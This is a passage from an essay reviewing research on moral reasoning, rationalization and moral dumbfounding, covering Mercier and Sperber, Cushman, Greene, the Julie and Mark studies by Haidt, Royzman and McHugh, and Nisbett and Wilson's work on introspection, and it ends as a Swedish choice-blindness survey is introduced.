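Mercier and Sperber argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others. A listener who believed everything he heard would be easy to cheat, so he checks new claims against what he already believes and what he knows of the speaker. A speaker he doesn't trust enough can still offer premises he accepts and show him that keeping them while rejecting her claim would be less coherent than accepting it. This resembles Paxton and Greene's consistency testing, except that the speaker tests the listener's commitments instead of her own.

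On this theory, people's habit of looking only for support is not a defect, because a speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for arguments against her own view, and the listener will supply them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased when they produce arguments but fairly good at judging other people's, and to reason best when they disagree with someone. Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10 per cent of people solve it alone, but 80 per cent got it right in experiments where they discussed it in groups. Transcripts show that most participants gave up their first answer only after the others had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong.

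Unlike most moral disputes, the puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Mercier and Sperber also accept that when everyone in a group agrees from the start, discussion tends to strengthen the shared opinion, because nobody looks for faults in it. The psychologist Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people then used it to reflect and weigh consequences.

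Partisan justification is a central case of reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's theory, which is also compatible with the argument above. When Anna persuades Ben that Robert treated her badly, the reasons she came up with after making her own judgement help to produce Ben's. By the first premise, she is therefore reasoning towards his judgement, though those reasons may have played no part in producing hers.

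### Cushman's useful fictions

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues that people benefit from inventing reasons for what they have done. On his account, people often act from instinct, habit or a social norm, without any belief or desire that would make the action sensible. Afterwards they work out what beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and adopt them. The resulting explanation of why they acted is false, but the new beliefs are often true because evolution, experience and culture have shaped instincts, habits and norms to be useful.

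His example comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of them toxic. A mother might avoid them only because everyone else does. She then reasons that the seafood must be dangerous, and can conclude that she should not feed it to her baby either.

Cushman compares this to working backwards from an action (a) to the desires (d) and beliefs (b) behind it, using Bayes' rule:

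P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

The probability that someone had particular desires and beliefs, given their action, is proportional to how likely those desires and beliefs would make the action, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose the mother wants a healthy baby and at first gives a weight of 0.2 to the belief that the seafood is dangerous and 0.8 to the belief that it is harmless. Someone who thought it dangerous would avoid it with a probability of 0.9, and someone who thought it harmless with a probability of 0.1. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the weight on the belief in danger rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent. The calculation treats her avoidance as if a belief had caused it, a fiction that is useful only because the taboo tracks a real danger. Cushman thinks that people's rationalising approximates this calculation, not that they literally do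 it.

Cushman is writing mainly about actions, but he sees something similar in reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust their principles and their intuitions until the two agree. A reader who recoils from incest and concludes that it damages families may have learned something true about incest in general, though it is false of Julie and Mark in the story. But Cushman uses "useful" to mean useful for survival and reproduction, and he leaves it to philosophers to decide whether they want that kind of improvement. A fear of strangers might once have kept people alive, but someone who rationalised it into a principle about foreigners would have a worse morality, even if the principle helped her survive.

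In one of the critical commentaries printed with Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the Fijian mothers whom researchers interviewed said the forbidden seafood could harm their babies. The mothers may have had a reason for avoiding it all along. Cushman could answer that rationalising the taboo would produce just this belief, and that interviews held afterwards can't show whether the belief or the avoidance came first.

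Jason D'Cruz argues that many rationalisations start from wishful thinking rather than a useful instinct. In one of his cases, a husband hides his credit card debt and tells himself that the truth would make his wife unbearably anxious. If he believes this, he may go on deceiving her until he loses a marriage he wanted to keep. Thomas and Sarnecka raise a different objection, saying that rationalisation sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate.

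Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that rationalisation mainly protects people's reputations. They cite an experiment in which being asked to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with local values. In their account, people stick to reasons they have made up because giving a reason commits them to acting on it later, and they lose credit with others if they do not.

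Wim De Neys's commentary is more favourable to justification after the fact. In the experiments he describes, people had to answer a reasoning problem immediately and could then think it over. Good reasoners often got the right answer the first time but struggled to explain why it was right until they had thought further. The further thinking did not change their answer, but it gave them an argument that other people could check.

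Cushman concedes more about post-hoc reasons than the title of his article suggests. If he is right, the mother's belief about the seafood did not cause her to start avoiding it, but it may keep her avoiding it. The belief also lets her draw conclusions that she could not have drawn from the taboo alone.

### When a defence becomes a rationalisation

Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not object to reasons merely because someone finds them after reaching a conclusion. Someone who is rightly confident that it is wrong to kill a patient for his organs may look for an argument afterwards. Someone who reads a study by ice cream manufacturers reporting that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life may reasonably assume that the study has a flaw and look for it. In their view, a person rationalises only when a distorting factor makes her favour the conclusion and then biases her search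 for reasons. A distorting factor is one that gives no good ground for the conclusion, such as Dana's wish to keep the money.

By this standard, a person can rationalise even with an excellent justification. Schwitzgebel (2007) writes in *What is "Rationalization"?* that she is still rationalising if her goals and sensitivities in using it "aren't right".

If the reasons given for a belief are good, it may not matter how the person came to hold it. The structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream, and other chemists could judge his case for it without asking about the dream. Schwitzgebel and Ellis answer that the quality of a moral argument is harder to check, and that a community whose members share a bias will not reliably catch its own bad arguments. They add that when someone gives her real grounds, the other person can challenge both her conclusion and what it rests on. If she is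 rationalising, he can refute everything she says without addressing what actually makes her hold the belief.

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Joshua Greene makes this kind of charge against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results, usually because they break a duty or violate someone's rights. He argues that deontological philosophy is "to a large extent an exercise in moral rationalization", whereas consequentialism, the view that only results ultimately matter, is more likely to involve genuine reasoning.

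Greene begins with the trolley cases, where most people accept pulling a switch to divert the trolley but condemn pushing a man in front of it. He proposes that the thought of pushing someone triggers an alarm-like emotion that evolved long before people could reason abstractly, and that the thought of pulling a switch does not. Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify treating the cases differently, but they keep finding counterexamples. One proposed principle is that it is wrong to use a person as a means. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a side track that loops back to the main one, so that the trolley will stop only if it hits the person on the loop. Diverting the trolley uses that person as a means, yet most people still approve. Greene suspects that the principles are attempts to justify a feeling.

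To make the claim testable, he defines deontological judgements by their typical verdicts rather than by how people reach them. Otherwise a judgement that came from emotion could not be deontological, and his thesis would be false by definition. He calls his argument speculative.

To fault deontologists, Greene has to claim that something irrelevant shaped their principles, not just that the principles came later than their intuitions. Many deontologists openly test principles against intuitions about cases, and Kant himself puts the verdict first in a passage that Greene quotes. Kant says there that the wrongness of masturbation strikes everyone who thinks of it, but that "it is not so easy to produce a rational demonstration".

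He has some evidence for it. Cushman and Greene report a study of about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, who judged trolley-like cases and then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Those who had read the switch case before the pushing case were about 30 per cent more likely to accept the doctrine, and specialists in ethics were no less affected by the order. The order in which someone reads two cases is no reason to accept a moral principle, so at least some of these philosophers were fitting the principle to verdicts they had just given.

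But the study does not show that an emotion produced the verdicts. Kumar and May think people unconsciously apply rules, such as a ban on battery, to the trolley cases. If so, a deontologist who later states such a rule may be reporting roughly what led to her verdict. Cushman, Young and Hauser also found, in an earlier study that Cushman and Greene cite, that people sometimes give up a distinction they cannot defend. One participant noticed that physical force had affected their judgement, and wrote that "that view is hard to justify now". Greene's charge is plausible for some deontological arguments, but he has not established it for the whole tradition. Consequentialists may also have found some of their arguments after reaching a verdict.

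### Whether the judgement would change

The judge and the reader who keeps finding new arguments respond differently when a reason fails. This suggests testing whether a person would revise the judgement if someone defeated the justification. The test applies the argument's first premise directly, since removing a reason that sustains a judgement should affect that judgement. It also does not rely on timing or on people's own accounts of their motives.

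Suppose Clara and Oskar each judge twenty cases and give a reason for every verdict. A friend then shows them, case by case, that their reason fails because they had the facts wrong.

| After the friend defeats the reason | Clara | Oskar |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the verdict | 14 | 2 |
| Keeps it because of another reason already given | 3 | 2 |
| Keeps it and finds a new reason | 1 | 13 |
| Keeps it and offers no reason | 2 | 3 |

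Clara revises 70 per cent of her verdicts and Oskar 10 per cent. Cases in which they had already given a second reason are not a fair test, because that reason could support the verdict without the first. Without these cases, Clara revises 14 of 17 verdicts (82 per cent) and Oskar 2 of 18 (11 per cent).

Clara may also be easily swayed. To check, the friend takes twenty similar cases and says only, "I'm not convinced." Clara withdraws five of her verdicts on these cases, and Oskar withdraws one. So disagreement alone probably explains about five of Clara's fourteen earlier revisions, and the failure of her reasons explains the other nine. The same subtraction leaves one revision for Oskar. Clara seems to hold nearly half her verdicts because of the reasons she states, and Oskar almost none of his.

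Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose a similar test. They ask whether the person would have been about as confident without the justification, whether she found another or gave up trying to justify her conclusion. They consider such confidence a sign of rationalisation, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Even a strongly motivated person may have to give up a conclusion when she can find no passable argument for it. If someone defeated all of Dana's excuses and she handed back the $20, she would pass the revision test, although she had been rationalising. She would fail their other test, which is whether she would have found the excuses good enough without her preference for the conclusion. Her attitude to anybody else who kept the money shows that she would not.

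The revision test also cannot show where a judgement came from, because it measures only what supports the judgement now. Clara may have condemned someone out of disgust and come to rely on her stated reason only later. Oskar may have reached his verdict by careful reasoning years ago but forgotten the steps, so that he now offers whatever reason comes to mind.

Keeping a judgement after losing an argument can also be sensible. A gap in a proof is no reason to doubt that one and one make two, and someone may be more certain that torturing a child is wrong than of any theory that explains why. Harman's objection to demanding immediate revision applies here too. People can take a long time to change their minds. Megan Phelps-Roper argued with strangers for years before she left her church, so a test based on any one of those conversations would have classed her with Oskar. The test works best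 over many cases and some time, and even then it does not show whether the verdicts are right.

### What the two main definitions imply

Neither Haidt nor Paxton and Greene require moral reasoning to help produce or sustain the judgement. Haidt's own examples require a loose reading of his definition, on which it covers reasons that come after the judgement, have no effect on it or serve only one side, provided the person goes through conscious steps. If "in order to reach a moral judgment" is meant strictly, the definition excludes anyone who justifies a settled verdict only to herself. The judge still qualifies because she has only a hunch when she starts to write, and Dana probably does too, because she is still deciding whether she may keep the money.

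Paxton and Greene expect reasons to come after the verdict, and they can also accept reasons that played no part in producing it. A reader who recoils from Julie and Mark and then checks her verdict against her principle about private acts is reasoning in their sense, even if the principle had nothing to do with her reaction. They differ from Haidt on partisan reasons. Someone who searches her commitments only for support is at best a doubtful case. Oskar, who replaces one mistaken fact with another, is not consulting his moral commitments at all, and neither is Clara if she withdraws fourteen verdicts only because she had the facts wrong. By Paxton and Greene's definition, neither of them has yet done any moral reasoning, even though Clara responds to reasons far better than Oskar does.

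## When people cannot give a reason: moral dumbfounding

Oskar kept three of his twenty verdicts after a friend defeated his reasons for them, and he gave no new reasons. If he had also admitted that he had none, psychologists would call him morally dumbfounded. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, defined this as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". Later definitions often leave out the stubbornness and the puzzlement. McHugh (2018), in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!”*, treats both as by-products, since anyone who keeps a judgement after running out of reasons will look stubborn and may well feel puzzled.

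Haidt and others use dumbfounding as evidence of how people reach their verdicts. When the reader who condemns Julie and Mark loses all her reasons but keeps her verdict, the verdict seems never to have depended on any of them. The usual explanation is that it came from an intuition, probably a quick feeling of disgust. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

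### The interviews of 2000

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia (McHugh gives the final sample as 30) about three stories. One was Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, which sets one person's interests against another's and so invites reasoning. The other two described taboo acts that harmed nobody. One of these was the story of Julie and Mark. In the other, Jennifer, a vegetarian who works in a pathology lab, cuts some flesh from a donated body that the lab is about to discard, then cooks it at home and eats it. The experimenter also asked the students to drink from a glass into which he or she had dipped a sterilised cockroach, a task that had nothing to do with morality.

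The interviewer played devil's advocate. When students said the siblings had done harm, he replied that they had not, and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. The share of students who thought the siblings' act was OK rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. The students defended their views on Heinz better than their views on the taboo stories, where they more often admitted having no reason or insisted that the act was "just wrong". Some were flustered, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded".

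Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, infer a dumbfounding rate of 68 per cent from these figures. That is the share of students who still condemned the siblings at the end, so it includes any who believed they had a good reason. McHugh notes that the original report does not give the number of students who were dumbfounded.

For almost two decades, these interviews were the only direct evidence of dumbfounding. Lund University's psychology department issued them as a 29-page report, but no peer-reviewed journal published them. Cushman and colleagues nevertheless list them among the studies that supplied a "central motivation" for the view that moral judgement is intuitive. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*, published in March 2025, still gives dumbfounding as a prominent example of intuitive judgement.

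### Whether anyone believed the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that most people never accept that the siblings did no harm. If so, the devil's advocate was countering people's reasons with a claim they did not believe. The researchers gave the story to 24 students and asked them to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that the sex would leave the relationship undamaged (25) or that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

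The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The students could choose reasons from a printed list and add their own. The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions, said it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur", and asked for reasons again with that in mind. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 also chose, at some point, a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looked like dumbfounding. Yet when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

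Some students had even given up reasons that the interviewer had not answered. One reason on the list was that the act could have harmed the siblings, which can be true even though it happened not to. Ten students had said that the act broke a moral norm, a reason that does not depend on harm, but seven of them went on to say that they had no strong reason. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons about harm. Most said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

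So an interviewer can make people look dumbfounded even when they have reasons. It is less certain that this happened in the 2000 study, because the original report does not give the interviewer's exact words, and he may have left the students freer to talk about harm.

Royzman and colleagues also think the original researchers dismissed some good reasons. The researchers counted students as dumbfounded for refusing the cockroach drink after hearing that it was safe, although finding a drink revolting is surely a reason not to drink it. The same problem arises with disgust at incest. Haidt's later work on the foundations of morality treats purity as a basic moral concern, and measures it partly by asking whether people should avoid disgusting acts that harm nobody. By that standard, a student who objected that incest is disgusting had given a moral reason, though the interviewer told her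 she had not.

### One student in fifty-three

To find out how many people are really dumbfounded, Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students three surveys over a semester. In the first, the students judged what Julie and Mark did. In the second, four weeks later, the researchers asked whether the students believed that the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students answered yes to both, which left them with no reason to condemn the siblings, but four of them had done so in the first survey.

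The researchers interviewed these four students and, where necessary, pointed out the inconsistency. One woman withdrew her verdict. Another kept hers and gave up the principle that harmless violations are acceptable. One man explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The other man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but did not change them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or 1.9 per cent, which is not significantly different from zero.

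The choice of denominator makes this figure look smaller. Thirty-nine of the 53 students could not have counted as dumbfounded. Only three people both qualified and actually condemned the siblings, and one of them was dumbfounded. A set of online lecture notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, adds that the 2000 study predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over the Heinz dilemma. Royzman and colleagues left Heinz out, so they did not test that prediction.

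Verdicts and beliefs did go together in their survey. Four of the 14 students who were left without a reason had condemned the siblings (29 per cent), compared with about 32 of the other 39 (82 per cent). But the students gave their verdicts a month before anyone asked them about harm, and some may have decided the act was wrong and inferred that it must be harmful. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but answer that a person who sincerely believes an act is harmful has a reason to condemn it, wherever the belief came from. This is a good reply to the charge that she is dumbfounded, but it does not explain what produced her verdict, because a belief she inferred from the verdict cannot have led her to it.

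### Endorsing a reason, stating it and applying it

McHugh and three co-workers repeated the original interviews in 2017 and again found dumbfounding. In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues turned to the estimate of one in 53. They point out that Royzman's group initially found four dumbfounded students, which is significantly more than zero. The number fell to one only after interviews that put the students under a different social pressure, to be consistent.

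Their main objection is that agreeing with a reason does not show that a person's judgement was based on it. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be full anyway because of a surfing competition, and the man says, "Yeah exactly!" He has endorsed a reason that played no part in his decision. Students who ticked a statement about harm may have done the same.

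McHugh and colleagues therefore set two further conditions for attributing a judgement to a principle. The person should state the principle in her own words before anyone suggests it, and apply it consistently in other situations. To check whether people applied a principle about harm, they asked participants to rate two people who do something that could hurt either of them, and to say whether boxing is wrong and whether contact sports such as rugby are.

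They ran three online studies using the story of Julie and Mark. After reading several counter-arguments, participants had to say how the act could be wrong when it had harmed nobody. They could answer that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. The table shows how many gave the last answer, first among all participants and then after the researchers excluded those who had a reason according to each test.

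| Participants excluded | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed a principle about harm or norms (Royzman's test) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Those who endorsed such a principle and also stated it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| The same, except that a harm principle counted only if they also applied it elsewhere | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

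Even by Royzman's test, about one in ten of the remaining participants were dumbfounded in the second and third studies. McHugh and colleagues conclude that dumbfounding is real but less common than the early reports suggested.

McHugh and colleagues have a strong argument against relying on endorsement alone. In each study, more than half of those who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' act had endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it (66 of 125 in the largest), so accepting a principle does not guarantee that people judge by it. The researchers add that their own test excludes only 7 of these 125 people, and they take this as the best evidence that it is more accurate. But someone who sees nothing wrong with the act is unlikely to write down a reason for condemning it, so the number was bound to fall. The lower number does not show that the test works for people who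 do condemn the act.

The test of consistent application is probably too demanding. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study endorsed the harm principle, stated it and applied it throughout. But hardly anyone thinks all risky activities are wrong. A woman may condemn siblings for risking their relationship and not object to rugby, because she thinks losing a brother is worse than breaking a rib. McHugh and colleagues accept that people might rely on narrower principles about particular kinds of harm, which the study's questions would miss.

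Running the studies online also does not remove all the pressure that Royzman and colleagues describe. No interviewer was watching, but participants still read in the question that the siblings had harmed nobody. Some may have taken this as an instruction to leave harm aside and said they could not think of a reason, much as Royzman's students did.

The two groups also disagree about answers such as "it's just wrong" and "because it's incest". The 2000 study treated such answers as a sign of dumbfounding, but Royzman and colleagues think they are often shorthand for a moral rule. Twenty of their 53 students gave such answers, and these students were more likely than the rest to believe that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it does no harm. McHugh and colleagues reply that repeating an intuition is not the same as giving a reason for it, though they counted these answers as statements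 of a norm to keep their estimates cautious. Royzman's reading seems fairer to a person who condemns incest in every case, because she is applying a rule even if she cannot justify it.

### Distraction, risk and other countries

If finding reasons takes slow, effortful thinking, distracting people should make dumbfounding more common. Haidt and Björklund (2008) mentioned an experiment of their own with this result but gave few details. McHugh (2018) reports four experiments, and distraction reduced reason-giving in only two of them. His group later ran a much larger preregistered study with 1,686 participants, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023). Distracted people gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but their verdicts did not change. According to the lecture notes, the study found no clear effect for the Julie and Mark scenario alone,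 possibly because it had too few participants to detect one.

This supports Haidt's view that people usually search for reasons after reaching a verdict, and that the search usually does not change the verdict. It also suggests that counts of dumbfounded people may be too high. Some of the distracted participants would have found a reason if they had been less distracted, so a person who cannot think of a reason during an experiment may still have one.

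Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people condemn harmless taboo acts because the acts risked causing harm. They changed Julie and Mark from siblings to first cousins so that nearly everyone wouldn't choose the harshest ratings. The more likely participants thought the act was to cause harm, the more wrong they rated it (a correlation of about 0.6). Disgust correlated with condemnation more strongly, at 0.8. Since disgust and perceived risk were also correlated, we can't tell from these figures which of them influenced participants' judgments.

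Stanley and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which some participants read about three ways the act could have done harm, and others read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating of the cousins' act from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, but it shows that a reason can affect how wrong people judge a taboo act to be. It does not show that people think of the risk when nobody mentions it, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone was dumbfounded.

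All the studies above used Western or mostly Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 165 people in China, 181 in India and 264 mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They found dumbfounding in all three samples, but the story that produced it most reliably differed. In Western samples, it is Julie and Mark. In China it was Jennifer's meal, though only 42 of the Chinese participants read all four stories. In the other two samples it was the trolley case in which someone pushes a man.

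The trolley result is surprising because dumbfounding is supposed to arise when an act harms nobody. Pushing the man kills him, and anyone who condemned the push could have given his death as the reason. Perhaps participants felt that saving five lives had already countered that objection. If so, they were dumbfounded because they could not reply to the counterargument, even though they had a reason for their verdict.

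### From silence to causes

The argument from dumbfounding has four steps:

1. Every reason a person gave for her verdict has failed, and she has kept the verdict.
2. If the verdict had rested on those reasons, she would have given it up.
3. So it did not rest on them.
4. So it did not rest on any reason.

Royzman's interviews cast doubt on the first step, because students stopped mentioning reasons that they still believed. The second step also has exceptions, because people can take a long time to give up a view after losing an argument for it.

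The last step does not follow even if the others are sound because, as May argues, a person can follow a principle she cannot state. People may find it especially hard to explain a taboo because they rarely discuss it. McHugh and colleagues mention a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected it in less than a minute, without debate. The members may have had good reasons, but nobody asked them to state any.

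Being able to state a reason is no better as evidence of what led to a judgement. Someone who writes that the siblings would ruin their relationship passes McHugh's test of stating a principle, but she may have thought of that reason only as she typed. Both groups measure which reasons people can give or accept after judging, but their disagreement is about what led to the judgement. To test that, researchers need to change a possible reason before people judge and see whether their verdicts change. Of these studies, only Stanley's last experiment does so.

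The findings are hardest to reconcile with Kohlberg's assumption that conscious reasoning in moral language produces people's verdicts. If McHugh's figures are right, between a tenth and a fifth of people hold a verdict on Julie and Mark that they cannot support in such language. The findings are compatible with Bucciarelli and colleagues' account, because people cannot be expected to report premises they are unaware of.

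The dispute over dumbfounding does not affect Haidt's definition of moral reasoning, because even a failed search for arguments fits it. If true dumbfounding is very rare, he loses the best-known illustration of his claim that reasoning seldom causes moral judgement, but he still has his other evidence.

Paxton and Greene's definition does not depend on dumbfounding either, though Royzman's last four interviews show some of the reasoning it describes. Two women saw that their verdict conflicted with a principle they had accepted, and each gave up either the verdict or the principle. A man who saw the same conflict and changed neither was also reasoning under the definition as worded, although he was the only student Royzman and colleagues counted as dumbfounded.

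## Whether people's stated reasons match what moved them

To test whether the risk of pregnancy affects people's verdicts on Julie and Mark, researchers could give 100 readers the usual story, in which the siblings use contraception, and another 100 a version in which they don't. If 80 readers in each group condemn the siblings, the risk made no difference to the total, even if everyone in the second group mentions birth defects. If 60 condemn them in the first group and 80 in the second, the risk did make a difference, and the researchers can then count how many people mention it.

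Varying the case and asking for reasons can catch people citing something that made no difference, or leaving out something that did. But this method reveals more about groups than about individuals. If 60 readers condemn the careful siblings and 80 condemn the careless ones, the risk moved about 20 of the readers who condemned the careless siblings, but the totals do not show which 20. A reader might also condemn the careless siblings for risking a child and the careful ones for endangering their relationship. Her stated reason would be true in each case, even though her verdict stayed the same.

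### Stockings, accents and job applicants

Haidt's claim that people often misexplain their own behaviour draws on Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) paper on everyday judgements, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

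In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who disliked him denied that this had affected how they rated his accent, though it had. They thought the accent had made them dislike him.

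The example closest to morality comes from Latané and Darley's experiments on helping. When more people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, each of them was less likely to help. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and they persistently said no.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly lead someone to respond as they did, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. They base this judgment on theories mostly picked up from their culture. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only be stating why people generally enjoy parties. An outsider could have given the same explanation, though it can still be true.

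Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction about outsiders. Women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job, and the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports matched the true effects almost perfectly for her intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but poorly for how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Other women, who hadn't seen the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone, did about as well on intelligence (0.98) and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

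That is a good standard, but the experiment's striking results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, and averaging hides any reader who knew she differed from the rest. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some of the people they call mistaken may have been right. In one study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Asked why they gave their answers, students rarely mentioned the word pairs and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But since 10 per cent gave the expected answer without a cue, about half of those who gave it after a cue would have done so anyway, and their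 explanations could be correct. The people who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings may also have been afraid of looking foolish.

The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by expecting people to be able to introspect the causes of a decision rather than the process of deciding. A shopper may be right that she was thinking about the knit without knowing what led her to choose the right-hand pair. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help anyone who wants to use justifications as Kohlberg did, because he needed them to show what produced the verdict.

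### Three principles about harm

Few people have reason to think hard about identical stockings. A study from 2006 applied a similar method to dilemmas about life and death. Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people's verdicts follow three principles, and whether people can state them:

- **Action:** harm caused by doing something is worse than the same harm caused by failing to do something.
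- **Intention:** harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect. (This is the doctrine of double effect.)
- **Contact:** harm caused by touching the victim is worse than the same harm caused without touching.

The study used 18 pairs of stories, six each for the principles of action, contact and intention. The two stories in a pair differed only in the feature that the principle concerns. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Each of three other stories is compared with Evan's. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling but does nothing, which tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man off with his own hands, which tests contact. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar down a side track, away from the five, knowing that the lever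 will also drop a man in front of it there. This tests intention, because Dennis, unlike Evan, does not need the man to fall in order to save the five.

Visitors to a website, 332 of whom were included in the analysis, rated each act or omission on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. In the other pair, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The differences ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points, or from 0.07 to 0.84 standard deviations, and most were small.

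The researchers then showed people up to five pairs of stories that they had rated in line with one of the principles. People saw the two stories side by side, with a reminder of which act they had found more permissible, and explained why. The table gives percentages of the 526 usable justifications, not of people, and the categories overlap.

| What the justification contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
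|---|---|---|---|
| A difference between the stories that accounts for the verdicts | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A proposed principle that does not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Doubt about how to justify the verdicts, or an admission of being unable to | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the stories differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A claim to have made a slip, or an appeal to facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

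People's verdicts followed both the action principle and the intention principle, but they could usually give an adequate justification for the first and usually could not for the second. When people did give an adequate justification, they cited the principle being tested 95 per cent of the time.

The bottom row contains the explanations most likely to be confabulated. Some people said that they must have clicked the wrong button, or that they had assumed the victim would somehow escape. Such slips do happen, but they should be equally common whichever principle a pair tests. People gave these explanations after 9 per cent of the intention and contact pairs they had judged, and after 5 per cent of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that at least some people made them up because they could not otherwise explain their judgments.

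The contact results fit neither pattern. Most people could name physical contact as the difference, but some then rejected it as morally irrelevant. It would be odd to reason consciously from a principle and disown it a few minutes later. The researchers think it more plausible that contact affected people's intuitions and that people discovered this only when they saw the stories side by side.

If people can discover one principle this way, they might have discovered the action principle too, so the 81 per cent does not show that they used it consciously. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. The result for intention may also look worse than it is, because the effects were mostly small and some people probably rated Evan more harshly than Dennis by chance, with no principle to report. But the gap between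 the principles remained when the researchers took the size of the effects into account.

This split contradicts two simple views of self-knowledge. People stated an adequate principle for only a third of the verdicts that followed the intention principle, although Kohlberg assumed that people judge by the principles they state. They did so well on the action principle that it is also hard to hold that people never know what guides their verdicts. Differences between the stories probably don't explain the split, since Evan's story appears in a pair for each principle. Whether a justification matches the verdict seems to depend on which principle the verdict followed.

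People in this study also had to explain less than people in the dumbfounding interviews did. They only had to say that Evan acted and Jeff did not, and nobody asked them why acting is worse. Similarly, someone who cannot say why incest is wrong may still know that she condemns the siblings because they committed incest.

### Defending answers they had not given

Another way to test justifications is to ask people to justify a verdict they never reached. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and gave them a survey on a clipboard. About half rated abstract moral principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether the state may monitor e-mail to fight crime. Both groups rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

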